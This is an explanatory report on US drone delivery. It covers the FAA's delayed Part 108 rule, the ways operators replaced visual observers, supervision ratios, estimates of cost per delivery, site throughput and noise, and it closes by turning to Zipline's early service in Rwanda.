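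The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave the pilots some support in a 2026 report, GAO-26-107648. According to Ryan, it found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. This suggests that the FAA had not fully worked out how the two would share the airspace when it proposed to change who gives way, though it doesn't show that the draft's right-of-way rule is unsafe.

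Better equipment could make much of the dispute unnecessary. If every drone could reliably detect aircraft that aren't transmitting, it could give way to them as it does now. If every low-flying aircraft had a transmitter, no drone would need to look for ones without a signal. So the disagreement is largely about who should pay for the equipment and what happens in the years before everyone has it.

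### A slow agency or a hard problem?

DroneXL (2026) says the rule missed its February deadline because the FAA faces an unanswered safety question, the dispute over right-of-way. It rejects "bureaucratic drift" at the agency as the reason.

This is convincing for the period since August 2025. The FAA reopened comments specifically on right of way and on the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position a few days before a presidential deadline, which it would hardly have done if it thought the matter was settled. The agency is also still running trials. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a programme on drones at airports and in controlled airspace. It follows an earlier phase that ended in 2025 after identifying further problems.

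But the public dispute can't explain the 41 months that the FAA took to write the draft, which is well over half of the time since the committee first met. The FAA may have spent part of that period on the collision problem, though outsiders can't tell how much, and its 2013 road map had already named the problem. Congress's deadline had little visible effect. The draft appeared within two months of the executive order, which suggests that it was nearly ready but hadn't been a priority. Slowness probably accounts for most of the delay before August 2025, and the right-of-way question for most of the delay since.

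The exemptions may also have made the rule less urgent. The largest delivery companies had a way to fly without it, and the FAA could limit the risk by approving one company, one aircraft and one area at a time. A general rule is harder to write because it has to cover operators the FAA knows much less about. It also places duties on pilots who have never applied to the FAA for anything to do with drones.

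Drone delivery expanded in 2026 without a general rule. By August, Amazon was flying from 11 sites in seven states and planned to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. So the lack of a rule can't have kept Amazon from serving customers, but it meant Amazon needed staff to manage exemptions, amendments and reviews in every new area.

A small company can't spread that cost over dozens of sites. By 2025, only seven drone companies held air carrier certificates. If the FAA issues the final rule in December 2026 and its estimate is right, deliveries under Part 108 will begin between late 2027 and late 2028.

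## How many people does an autonomous delivery need?

The exemptions that let companies fly before Part 108 also required them to employ many people. Around 2022, a delivery drone could fly its whole route without anyone steering, but staff still prepared it, watched the sky around it and took legal responsibility for it. On one UPS route, a single Matternet M2 needed a remote pilot and two visual observers, according to the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023). The pilot stood at one end and an observer at the other.

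| Role around 2022 | Work | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Took responsibility for the flight, often from beside the launch pad | Control rooms where one pilot oversees many drones |
| Visual observers | Watched for other aircraft and warned the pilot | Detect-and-avoid equipment |
| Ground crew | Inspected, loaded and launched the drone | Loading stands and docks, and shop staff who load orders |
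| Maintenance staff | Repaired drones and looked after batteries | Automatic health checks and charging pads |
| Customer | Laid out a marker for the drone to find (Amazon) | An app for choosing the drop point, and cameras that check it |

UPS's observers had to hold an FAA drone pilot's licence and pass the company's course. Its maintenance technicians needed an FAA mechanic's or repairman's certificate.

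In March 2023 UPS asked to move its pilots to a control room in Kentucky, from which they would run flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. If the observers stayed, the move would raise the staff on the example route from three to four, because a third observer would have to replace the pilot on site. UPS also asked to replace the observers with radar. It would then start with one pilot and two ground workers for each drone, which is again three people. The ground workers would do everything the observers had done except watch the sky.

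Other companies also cut the ground work. At a Walgreens in Little Elm, Texas, trained store employees attached orders to Wing's drones (The Verge Today, 2022), so Wing didn't need its own loaders there. Zipline's docks and Wing's loading stands later removed more of the handling. Amazon has automated less. The Florida plans it gave the FAA in 2025 still included much the same inspections, battery work and loading as at College Station.

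### Why observers kept service areas small

The FAA required enough observers to watch at least two miles of airspace around each drone in flight. UPS could manage with two or three because its drones flew fixed routes. Home deliveries go in every direction, so observers would have to cover a circle two miles wider in radius than the service area. If one observer can watch two miles in every direction, a service that reaches *R* miles needs at least

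(*R* + 2)² / 2²

observers. That is three for a one-mile service, 13 for five miles and 23 for the 7.5 miles that Amazon's MK30 can reach. The true numbers would be higher, since circles can't cover an area without overlapping. A company would need all 23 people on every shift, however few customers placed an order.

Companies therefore stayed close to their launch sites. Those without permission to fly without observers often had delivery areas of just a few square miles, according to Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. Sacra's *BVLOS approvals enable scalable drone delivery*, a market research note based partly on an interview with a Wing director, puts Wing's reach at one to two miles with observers and about five without. The longer reach makes the delivery area between six and 25 times larger.

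### Four replacements for a pair of eyes

UPS replaced its observers with a ground radar made by Raytheon, which can find an aircraft whether or not it broadcasts its position. Software predicts whether the aircraft and the drone will stay at least 2,000 feet apart horizontally or 250 feet vertically. If they might not, the aircraft's icon on the pilot's screen turns red, a voice calls "warning, warning", and the pilot has to move the drone. Each new area needs its own radar because a radar covers only its surroundings, and the method still depends on the pilot reacting in time.

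UPS first checked that the radar could track aircraft, then tried it with a drone and a pilot, and finally measured how well the pilot's avoiding manoeuvres worked. It gave the results to the FAA in confidence. The Air Line Pilots Association (a union) and a trade group for crop-dusters objected that outsiders couldn't check them. The FAA replied that it had reviewed the confidential material, and that human observers get tired and distracted. Both points are fair, but the public still has no figure for how often the radar misses an aircraft. The FAA (2023) announced UPS's approval on 6 September 2023. The approval allowed the method in principle, but UPS still needed the FAA to validate the radar before using it.

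Zipline's drone carries microphones that can detect other aircraft up to two miles away and a receiver that collects position signals from aircraft that transmit them, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel two miles, so at that range the microphones detect an aircraft's position about nine seconds late. If a light aircraft at 115 mph and a Zipline drone at 60 mph fly straight at each other, they cover two miles in about 41 seconds. The delay leaves a little over 30 seconds to turn away, which should be ample. Quiet aircraft are a bigger problem, because a glider has no engine to hear and a hot-air balloon is silent between bursts of its burner.

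CNBC reported a certification in May 2023, but Zipline was still asking that month to use its microphone system in place of observers, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc* (2023). On 18 September the FAA (2023) announced its approval for the Salt Lake City area and Bentonville, Arkansas. The approval seems to have been the first "summary grant", in which the FAA relies on an earlier exemption for a similar operation, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights* reported. The FAA cited UPS's exemption, though the resemblance is loose because UPS's system is a radar that alerts a person, while Zipline's aircraft carries microphones and reacts by itself. Zipline had also spent years testing the microphones with the FAA, which was probably better evidence than the precedent.

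Wing relies heavily on radio to detect other aircraft. Its software first checks the position signals that aircraft broadcast, and the drone then uses detect-and-avoid technology in flight, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*. Radio receivers miss any aircraft without a transmitter. Wing also received a summary grant in late 2023, without the long analysis that a new exemption usually needs, so it too has little public evidence.

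Wing and other operators share their planned routes before take-off to keep one company's drones away from another's. If a Wing drone is due to cross a street at a certain height and time, another company's software can choose a different path or time. On 30 July 2024 the FAA (2024) allowed Wing and Zipline to share airspace around Dallas in this way. The companies had begun with simulations in 2023 and then made thousands of live flights, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

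Shared planning works only between participating companies, and only while each drone keeps to its plan. The companies report good results so far. Flytrex, which also delivers around Dallas, said the software resolved every conflict between its plans and Wing's in early 2026, according to DroneLife. By June, Flytrex counted nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlapped with other operators' flights (sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026)). These figures show that the plans didn't clash, but they don't measure how close the drones came to one another in the air.

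Warwick's *Amazon Prime Air Deploys Onboard Detect-And-Avoid For Drones* reports that Amazon chose cameras. Software searches the images for aircraft and steers the drone away from any it finds. A camera can detect an aircraft that makes no noise and sends no signal, but from two miles away, a light aircraft with a 36-foot wingspan looks less than half as wide as the full moon. Fog, glare and a background of trees make it harder to see.

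In August 2023, Amazon asked to fly without observers, and Fortune (2024) reported the FAA's approval at the end of May 2024. Amazon said it had submitted test data and details of the system's design, operation and maintenance. It also flew the drone near real planes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon in front of FAA inspectors. These staged encounters show that the system can work, but there were too few to establish how rarely it fails. The approval first covered the older MK27 in College Station, so Amazon could have expanded there some months before it launched the MK30 near Phoenix.

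Amazon has since left the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, over the right-of-way dispute. According to Flying's *Amazon Breaks From Commercial Drone Industry on Safety*, Amazon wants the FAA to require every delivery drone to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. It says its MK30 drone has already avoided potentially fatal collisions with crewed aircraft. Amazon has an interest in such a rule, which would cost it little and its rivals more. But if its claim about the MK30 is true, drones can't rely on radio signals alone to avoid crewed aircraft.

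### What the pilot does when something goes wrong

Blanks writes in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that Wing's pilots have no joystick and step in only when an alert requires it. The drone checks its own condition and carries out the first response to a problem. If someone has to handle the drone, for example to move it on its charging pad, Wing sends a ground worker based nearby.

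Under UPS's procedures, software and the pilot share the work when something fails. If the M2 can no longer fly safely, it automatically releases a parachute, which has a separate battery in case the main power has failed. If it loses its connection because its main flight computer fails, it lands at the nearest alternate landing area while the pilot works through a checklist for a disconnected aircraft. If the control software in Kentucky fails, the pilot switches the drone to a backup station and tries to reconnect or land it.

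In less urgent cases, such as another aircraft approaching, the pilot can tell the drone to hold, reverse course, resume or land immediately. If the drone leaves its area, the pilot must alert air traffic control at once. UPS must report the event to the FAA within 24 hours and later explain the cause.

### From one drone per pilot to 100

A pilot who makes few decisions can oversee many drones, but permission to do so came in steps. UPS planned to start with one drone per pilot, and Practical Ecommerce reported that its control software would let an operator fly up to three. The FAA's certification documents for Amazon's MK27-2 (FAA (2022)) and Wing's Hummingbird (FAA (2024)) assumed up to 20. Those figures describe the manufacturers' plans, not permission to run a service that way.

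Wing's later figures come from waivers to Part 107. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-01959* (2025) let one pilot fly up to 50 drones for about three months, but only where the public had no access. That September the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-01254* (2025) raised the number to 100 and allowed flights over people. It still required visual observers and, like any Part 107 waiver, did not cover paid delivery beyond line of sight. In slides for the United Nations' aviation agency, Zipline (2026) lists a ratio of 100 drones per pilot among its approvals but gives no date or conditions.

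The last column of the table shows the pilot's time per flight when the pilot is fully occupied, calculated by dividing a 12-minute flight by the supervision ratio.

| Date | Company | Drones per pilot | Status | Pilot time per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Amazon | 20 | Design assumption | 36 seconds |
| September 2023 | UPS | 1, later up to 3 | Paid delivery | 12 minutes, later 4 |
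| January 2024 | Wing | 20 | Design assumption | 36 seconds |
| May 2025 | Wing | 50 | Waiver for closed areas | 14 seconds |
| September 2025 | Wing | 100 | Waiver, with observers | 7 seconds |
| By 2026 | Zipline | 100 | Company lists it as approved | 7 seconds |

Increasing the number of drones per pilot from one to 20 saves more than 11 minutes of pilot time per flight, while going from 20 to 100 saves only another 29 seconds. If a worker spends even two minutes inspecting and loading each drone, a company with 20 drones per pilot saves more labor by automating the loading than by giving each pilot more drones.

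The number of drones a pilot can safely oversee depends on how often more than one needs help at the same time. Suppose each drone needs attention once every 100 flight hours and each problem takes five minutes to handle. With 100 drones in the air, a pilot gets about one problem an hour, with about an 8% chance that another begins before the first is over. With 20 drones, the chance is under 2%. These estimates assume that faults are unrelated, but Amazon's two false landings within four minutes were related.

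*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Oregon State University and Wing, is the best public test of high drone-to-pilot ratios. Six pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions, with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air in the first and 80 to 100 in the second. In each session the researchers staged one encounter with a crewed aircraft, then two at once, and then bad weather that should have made the pilot pause all flights.

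The pilots wore heart-rate monitors, eye trackers and muscle sensors, and software used the readings to estimate their workload on a scale of 0 to 100. Their workload generally stayed in the normal range, from 20 to 59, and did not differ significantly between the sessions. The pilots looked most at the map of crewed aircraft and second most at Wing's own display. Much of their work was therefore watching for crewed aircraft, as visual observers used to do, but on a screen and over an area of 37 by 20 miles.

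Adams and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Even if all six pilots coped, it is plausible that as many as 39% of pilots would not, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. All six did the harder session second, after they had practised. They also knew roughly when the weather would change, and the staged problems did not include a faulty drone. The study still makes it plausible that one pilot can manage 100 drones on a normal day, because pausing a hundred drones takes the same command as pausing one.

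### Did growth follow the approvals?

Walmart's drone deliveries increased the most. The retailer made just over 10,000 from 36 stores between 2021 and autumn 2023, according to Practical Ecommerce, or about 280 per store. By June 2025 its total had passed 150,000, according to Sacra's *Few Operators Doing Consumer Drone Delivery*. Its monthly average rose from a few hundred deliveries to more than 6,000.

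The timing fits, since Zipline and Wing got permission to fly without observers in late 2023 and Walmart announced an expansion with both companies in January 2024. The expansion would add 1.8 million households in North Texas, according to Axios' *Commercial drones clear major hurdle in Dallas* (2024). But Wing had only recently become a Walmart partner, and its chief executive, Adam Woodworth, credited the expansion to customers' response (DroneLife, 2024). Walmart's growth therefore reflects a new partner and more stores as well as the end of observers.

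Zipline's worldwide total is weaker evidence of the US approval's effect than it looks. The company took 2,684 days to make its first million deliveries and 699 to make its second, which it reached in January 2026 (DroneXL's *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway*). The second million therefore began around February 2024, a few months after the approval. But Zipline had already made 750,000 deliveries by September 2023. If that figure was up to date, it was making about 1,500 a day or more that winter, as many as it averaged over the next two years. Most of the increase in pace must have come earlier, in Africa. The approval's effect was on range in the United States, where it let Zipline's drones fly nearly twice as far as earlier permissions had (Flying's *Zipline Flies Without Ground Observers Under ‘Holy Grail’ of Drone Approvals*) and so cover nearly four times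 the area.

Amazon's growth came much later than its approval to fly without observers. It had made only 100 US deliveries by May 2023, when it still needed observers. The approval came a year later, and by August 2026 Amazon was making thousands of deliveries a day. In between, Amazon changed its aircraft and moved its launch pads beside its same-day warehouses, and the FAA began reviewing many sites at once. DroneXL's *How a drone delivery hub gets approved* (2026) attributes most of the growth to the FAA's change, noting that companies spent six years getting through federal review one market at a time.

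UPS's experience is the clearest sign that dropping observers was not enough. UPS got its approval before Amazon, Wing and Zipline, yet in September 2026 DroneXL's tracker of delivery operators covered those three but not UPS. UPS had planned fixed routes, a radar for each area and one pilot per drone, so it still needed about as many people for each flight as before. Wing and Zipline used equipment carried on the drone and let each pilot oversee many more flights.

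Large-scale home delivery could hardly have begun without the approvals, because no company could have posted 23 observers around every site. But Zipline's growth was still speeding up more than two years after it stopped needing observers. The number of businesses that deliver through Zipline rose 13-fold in the first half of 2026, the company told Fortune (2026).

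## What does a delivery cost, and what limits the number a site can make?

Flying without observers removed a large cost. Watching the sky around an MK30's full range would take 23 people. At an illustrative $25 an hour each, they would cost $575 an hour, or $11.50 a delivery at a site making 50 deliveries an hour. The remaining costs are the aircraft, batteries, maintenance, staff, the site and the approvals. Some rise with every flight, because each flight adds wear to the drone and its battery. Others, such as rent, are the same whether a site gets 20 orders a day or 1,000.

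### The cost of one delivery

The pilot's share is the easiest to calculate:

pilot cost per delivery = hourly pay ÷ (drones per pilot × deliveries per drone per hour)

As an illustration, suppose a pilot costs $50 an hour and each drone makes 2.5 deliveries an hour, spending 12 minutes on each flight and 12 on loading and charging. The pilot then adds $20 to the cost of each delivery with one drone per pilot, $1 with 20 drones, and 20 cents with 100.

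Making more trips an hour with each drone saves as much as giving each pilot more drones. In the Irish Examiner's *Drone deliveries in Cork*, Manna's chief executive, Bobby Healy, says that one pilot can manage ten aircraft, which can make 80 deliveries an hour if they are fully busy. If the pilot costs $50 an hour, that is about 63 cents a delivery, less than the $1 for a pilot with 20 slower drones. According to Sacra's *Amazon well-funded but operationally challenged*, Manna's removable cargo bay also holds the battery, so a single swap reloads and recharges the drone in about a minute. Manna's flights take under three minutes each way. Amazon's MK30 needs about 12 minutes to fly to the edge of its range and back, so it could not make more than five such trips an hour even if loading took no time.

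Staff on the ground can cost more than the pilot. A runner has to carry each order from the restaurant to the launch pad, and Sacra's *Ground robots enable suburban drone delivery* reports that a runner moves 10 to 15 bags an hour. At $25 an hour, the runner adds $1.67 to $2.50 per order, roughly three or four times Manna's pilot cost.

The table adds up all the costs for an imaginary site that is open 15 hours a day. The inputs are round numbers, not figures from any company's accounts. The pilot is always busy because their control room serves several sites.

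| Illustrative cost per delivery | 20 deliveries a day | 100 a day | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, $50 an hour for 20 drones | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Ground staff, $25 an hour, two people (three at the busiest site) | $37.50 | $7.50 | $1.13 |
| Rent and equipment, $500 a day | $25.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Approvals and paperwork, $300 a day | $15.00 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Aircraft, $50,000 each, replaced after 25,000 flights | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
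| Batteries, maintenance and electricity | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | $82.00 | $20.00 | $6.43 |

With the same drone and the same wages, a delivery costs nearly 13 times as much at the quietest site as at the busiest. Manna's experience fits this pattern. Bobby Healy said in The Vertical Space's July 2024 podcast *#70 Bobby Healy, Manna* that coffee deliveries at first made money mainly at weekends, when the drones were busier. Weekday deliveries became profitable once higher volume "diluted the fixed cost per location".

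At the busiest site, more than half of the cost comes from the aircraft, batteries, maintenance and electricity, so the cost of a delivery depends heavily on how many flights each drone makes in its working life. Healy says each Manna aircraft can make 70,000 to 80,000 flights before the company writes it off. Four aircraft could then have made all of the roughly 250,000 deliveries that Manna had completed by April 2026. Manna operates in three countries and must own many more than four, so few of its drones, if any, can have flown that much, and the figure is probably an engineering estimate.

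Business Insider reported in 2022 that Amazon's drones cost $146,000 each to build. That is about $2 a delivery if a drone lasts 75,000 flights, but $29 if it lasts 5,000. Amazon may well have retired drones early, since it replaced the MK27-2 with the MK30 after about two years of customer service. Crashes also shorten the average life. If each of the five accidents reported between October 2025 and July 2026 had destroyed a $146,000 drone, the loss would be between 80 cents and $3.65 per package Amazon delivered.

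### Estimates from 88 cents to $484

The lowest well-known estimate came from ARK Invest, an American fund manager that specialises in new technology. In *How Can Amazon Charge $1 for Drone Delivery?* (2015), its analyst Tasha Keeney calculated that Amazon could deliver a package by drone for about 88 cents. Keeney assumed 400 million packages a year and operating costs of almost $350 million. About $300 million of that was pay for 6,000 operators, each overseeing 10 to 12 drones. Maintenance came to $15 million and electricity to only $4 million, or one cent a package.

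Keeney was about right on supervision, since Manna's pilots now handle ten drones each. Other assumptions were much too optimistic. Keeney priced a drone at $1,000 to $3,000, and Amazon's drones cost at least 48 times as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of staff to load the drones, which would add 83 cents at two minutes a parcel. Keeney also seems to have assumed that the 6,000 operators take no days off. Giving them a five-day week would raise the total by about 30 cents, to roughly $1.18. Keeney did warn that labour was the one input that could push the cost above $1.

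In *Amazon Drones Could Deliver a Package in Under Thirty Minutes*, Keeney (2015) of ARK also expected Amazon to break even after the first year on an investment of about $130 million. Soper and Day reported that by April 2022 Amazon had spent more than $2 billion on its drone programme without starting a service.

ARK invests in companies it expects to grow, so it benefits if others share its optimism. It has since put money into Zipline and Manna. ARK's *How To Invest In Zipline* (2023) still forecast deliveries for less than $1 at scale, but said costs would fall "over the coming decades". The 2015 articles treated the low price as available once the FAA allowed the service.

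Amazon's own figures were far higher. According to Business Insider's report on internal documents, a delivery in the company's 2022 trials cost at least $484, and Amazon projected $63 for 2025. Later articles disagree about whether the $63 is a cost or a loss. *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more* (Molla) describes it as Amazon's loss on each package, while DroneXL calls it an expense. Business Insider's original headline says that Amazon "will pay a whopping $63 per package", so it is a cost. At the $9.99 fee that Amazon charged Prime members in late 2024, it would lose about $53 on a $63 delivery.

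eMarketer's *Amazon says its drone deliveries will launch later this year* compares the $63 with outside estimates of Amazon's delivery costs on the ground. These were $3.47 per package in Amazon's own network and $4.50 to $5.50 with other carriers. The drone would therefore have cost about 18 times as much as Amazon's own vans.

Amazon had less reason than ARK to impress investors, because it wrote its projection for internal use. Its planners could still have been too hopeful, as Wilke was in his 2019 forecast. Nobody has published the actual cost of a delivery in 2025. Volume alone could explain most of the planned fall from $484 to $63, since both figures are within the illustrative model's range for a very quiet site.

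Manna's figure of about $4 is the company's current target, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. That makes it weaker evidence than a measured cost, and Sacra does not list the costs it includes. Sacra says the figure could fall to $1 as volume grows. Healy had earlier forecast a "fully loaded" cost of about $1, according to FreightWaves' *DroneWaves*. He also has a strong interest in the number, because Manna closed a $50 million funding round in April 2026, with ARK among the investors.

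Healy says that Manna makes money on every delivery but that the company as a whole does not. It employs 175 people, many of whom presumably develop the aircraft or prepare new sites. Manna had made more than 250,000 deliveries by April 2026, and Dynamo's *92 Million Homes, 10 Years* (2026) reports over 300,000 flights by early August, which suggests very roughly 150,000 deliveries a year. If each employee costs an illustrative $60,000 a year, the payroll comes to about $70 a delivery. This is not what a mature service would cost, but it shows how much the cost per delivery depends on which expenses are counted.

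| Estimate | Amount per delivery | What it is | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK, 2015 | $0.88 | Forecast of operating cost at 400 million packages a year | A fund manager, later an investor in Zipline and Manna |
| Amazon, 2022 | At least $484 | Cost during trials | Amazon's internal documents |
| Amazon, for 2025 | $63 | Projected cost | Amazon's internal documents |
| Manna, 2020s | About $4 | Target per flight | Sacra, describing a company that was seeking investment |

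### Does the service pay for itself?

Amazon has cut its prices for drone delivery. In late 2024 it charged Prime members $9.99 per delivery and other customers $14.99. By August 2026 delivery was free for Prime members on orders of $50 or more and $2.99 on smaller ones, and other customers paid $4.99.

Lower prices do not show that costs have fallen. Herrera points out that Amazon subsidises its whole delivery system with fees from the merchants who sell on its site and from more than 200 million Prime members. It could run drones at a loss for years if fast delivery kept those members. In late 2024 the service was still "deeply unprofitable", according to press coverage quoted by Molla, but Amazon did not disclose the size of the loss.

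Whether drones are economical also depends on what they replace. A van is cheap because one driver delivers many parcels on one route, and a drone carrying one parcel at a time can hardly match that. But vans don't usually arrive within 30 minutes, so the fairer comparison is with a driver who makes a special trip. *ARK Invest is betting on underdog drone delivery company Manna* (Lazarus, 2026) puts that driver's cost at about $10 per order in the United States. It compares this with the few cents that Manna spends on electricity, but leaves out the cost of Manna's pilots, ground staff and aircraft.

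With the illustrative inputs above, a site would need about 280 deliveries a day to bring its cost down to $10 per delivery. Amazon said in August 2026 that its drones made thousands of deliveries a day from 11 sites. If that meant 3,000, the average site made about 270, close enough to 280 that small changes in wages or aircraft life would determine whether Amazon's drone deliveries cost less than a driver's.

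No drone company is known to cover its full costs from home delivery. Manna's chief executive claims that the company makes a profit on each flight. Amazon's August announcement gave prices and customer numbers but no costs. PPC Land noted that it also left out the number of new sites, what they would cost and how many aircraft they would need. Sucharita Kodali, a retail analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Amazon was still working out the economics (Funk, 2026, *Amazon drones attack suburbs nationwide as delivery pilot expanded*).

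Dividing an established site's full yearly cost by its deliveries that year would answer most of the question. The cost would have to include replacement aircraft, ground staff, approvals and the site's share of the control room. Comparing the result with the average amount that customers and merchants pay per delivery would show whether the site covers its costs. Even if it does, the company could still be far from recovering what it spent on development.

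### What limits a site's deliveries?

A site's deliveries are limited first by how many drones it can launch an hour. In December 2024, Amazon's site in Tolleson, Arizona, could launch seven an hour, DroneXL reported. At $50 an hour, a pilot assigned only to that site would have cost about $7 a delivery, however many drones the pilot was allowed to oversee. Amazon projected 1,000 flights a day for each Florida site, which would require about one launch a minute. At 2.5 deliveries per drone per hour, each site would need at least 24 drones in constant use.

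Amazon's goal of 500 million drone packages a year would require nearly 1,200 sites, even if each averaged the 1,150 deliveries a day that the FAA's national environmental review allows. Herrera reports that Amazon has at least 65 of the small warehouses it uses for its fastest deliveries.

Rent and approvals cost the same however long a site is open, so longer hours can spread those costs over more deliveries. Around the end of 2024, Amazon's drones flew only in daylight, which limited its Tolleson site to about 70 deliveries on a ten-hour winter day. Florida's longer hours also cover the evening, when many people order food.

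Bad weather stops some flights. Amazon says the MK30 can fly in light rain, but high winds and heavy rain still disrupt drone services (Mogg, 2026, *Delivery Drone Services Are Taking Off, But Major Challenges Still Exist*). Manna claims 97% availability in Irish weather. The other 3% is about 11 days a year, but the timing matters more than the total. Healy says road couriers can't meet demand when it rains. If drones are grounded on the same wet evenings, the company loses some of its best hours, and a shop that promises quick delivery needs drivers in reserve.

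Amazon says that more than 60% of the items its customers buy most often are eligible for drone delivery, despite the five-pound limit. A basket is less likely to qualify, because every item in it has to. If 60% of items qualify and a customer picks three at random, all three qualify only about 22% of the time. Around the end of 2024, Amazon could also deliver only one item at a time, so an order for two items would have taken two flights.

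Longer range would reach more homes but cut the number of deliveries each drone could make. Josh Lowitz, whose research firm studies Amazon's customers, told Fortune that a range of 15 miles instead of seven would let the company reach rural areas. The service area would be 4.6 times as large, but a round trip to its edge would take about 25 minutes at the MK30's top speed, up from about 12. With 12 minutes on the ground between flights, a drone making those trips would complete about 1.6 deliveries an hour instead of 2.5. The extra customers would also be more spread out, so orders would grow by less than the area.

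Many homes within range can't receive a parcel because they don't have enough clear space. Lowitz said Amazon needs a clear circle with a 10-foot radius, which is about 314 square feet. Molla gives the requirement as only three square metres, or about 32 square feet. Ten feet is about three metres, so the smaller figure may be a misstatement of the same rule. Funk reports that trees, landscaping and inflatable pools can get in the way. Zipline's lowered pod needs much less room, so it should reach some gardens that Amazon can't.

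Apartments are harder still, since most residents have no private ground for a parcel to land on. Amazon keeps its drones mainly in the suburbs and uses a different service, Amazon Now, for 30-minute delivery in denser areas. Healy's target in the United States is 92 million detached family homes. Uber and Zipline want to make a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029. *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the harder test is now at the destination, in places such as apartment complexes and shared courtyards.

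Customers also have to keep ordering. Kodali expects some people to try drone delivery out of curiosity and says it isn't clear how often they will return. The best evidence that they will return often is Wing's service in Australia, which in 2022 made about one delivery a day for every 70 to 100 residents. An Amazon site's 175 square miles would hold about 450,000 people at the density of the illustrative suburb used earlier. If they ordered at Wing's rate, the site would receive 4,500 to 6,500 orders a day, several times what the FAA's review allows, and launch capacity would be the main limit. But the Australian customers lived close to shops and restaurants, and Amazon mostly sells things that people buy less often than meals.

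Kodali thinks drones may prove more useful for urgent, light items such as prescription medicines. Healy disagrees and calls coffee and takeaway food the "killer app", because people buy them daily and hospitals generate too few orders to keep drones busy. A site with fixed costs of $1,500 a day could cover them by earning $50 on each of 30 urgent deliveries or $3 on each of 500 coffees. Healy says customers who order delivery from Manna's coffee shop spend more than twice as much as those who visit, since they usually buy for the whole household. A busy coffee route could also carry the occasional prescription at little extra cost, but medical deliveries would do little to build the volume that coffee needs.

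### Noise and local objection

Drone noise mostly reaches people who didn't order anything. At a site making 1,000 deliveries a day, people living beside the launch pads could hear 2,000 passes, one out and one back for each order. That is two a minute over Florida's permitted hours. People living farther away might hear only the deliveries on their own street.

The FAA judges this noise mainly by an average. It adds up the sound energy of a whole day, spreads it over 24 hours and counts each flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten. For daytime flights the result is

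*L* = *S* + 10 log₁₀ *N* − 49.4

where *N* is the number of passes and *S* is the sound exposure level, the energy of one pass compressed into a single second. The FAA generally treats noise as significant for homes when a project raises the average by at least 1.5 decibels, to 65 or above. Suppose that each pass has an exposure level of 80 decibels, an illustrative figure. A hundred passes a day then give an average of about 51 decibels, and 1,000 give about 61. It would take roughly 2,750 to reach 65. A household could therefore hear a drone more than once a minute throughout a 15-hour day without the FAA finding a significant impact. This helps to explain how the agency can keep reaching that finding while residents keep complaining.

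Drones sound quieter on the ground when they fly higher. Sound from a small source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. Manna flew at 45 metres when it started in Dublin and plans to fly at 80 metres in Cork, which should make each pass about five decibels quieter. The drone still has to come down to 14 metres to deliver, where it would be about 15 decibels louder than at 80. Healy says that it stays there for 25 seconds and that Manna has received 10 complaints in its main Dublin area since it fitted new motors and propellers in October 2025. Manna counts those complaints itself, and people annoyed by a drone may not know whom to call.

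Amazon similarly says that a drop-off lasts about 30 seconds and is quieter than a delivery truck idling at the kerb, and that a drone at cruising height sounds like a window fan on low. Both comparisons are for a single flight, but the people who complain may be hearing dozens, because every drone parcel needs its own flight, whereas a van makes many of its stops on one trip down the street.

Local objection can also add to the cost of expansion. Healy told the Irish Examiner that Manna has to go through a "huge engagement process" with councils and residents for each new Irish location, but that its US licence covers the whole country. Approvals in the illustrative model therefore cost more in Ireland, where each site's deliveries have to cover the cost of a separate process.

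Herrera reports that Amazon left its first two American sites, Lockeford and College Station, and that residents complained about a loud buzz, but gives no reason from Amazon for leaving. In Lockeford, cost alone is enough to explain the departure. Even if the town's 4,000 residents had ordered as often as Wing's Australian customers, the site would have made only 40 to 57 deliveries a day. At the illustrative model's fixed costs of $1,550 a day, that is $27 to $39 a delivery before the cost of any flying.

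College Station is a larger place, so noise may have mattered more there. Amazon had other reasons to move, though, since it was shifting its drones to launch pads beside same-day warehouses that hold many more products. Mogg reports that residents of Texas and Michigan have also complained about drone noise from Amazon's newer sites.

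## Why did routine service come to Rwanda before the United States?

Comparing countries helps separate the causes of delay, because some companies have flown the same aircraft under more than one regulator. Zipline is Californian, but its first routine service was in Rwanda, where it began flying blood to hospitals in October 2016. It did not fly without visual observers in the United States until about 2023. Wing, Manna and Meituan also built much of their early business outside the United States. If regulation alone explains the American delay, a company that got permission early in another country should have grown quickly there.

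### Blood by parachute

Only a few places in Rwanda collect and store blood, and hospital staff used to drive to a regional blood bank to fetch it. Fortune (2019) put the country's road network at 3,000 miles, only a quarter of it paved, and rain washes much of it away. Rwandan hospitals can't store platelets or plasma, so staff had to make the trip whenever a patient needed them.

In 2015 Rwandan officials suggested to Zipline's Keller Rinaudo that the company try to fix this. The government opened its airspace to Zipline, and President Paul Kagame launched the service on 14 October 2016. UPS and the vaccine alliance Gavi had put $1.1 million into the project, according to DW's *Medical drones take flight in Rwanda*. Rwanda's government ran the hospitals, signed the contract and controlled the airspace, so Zipline could settle nearly everything with one party.

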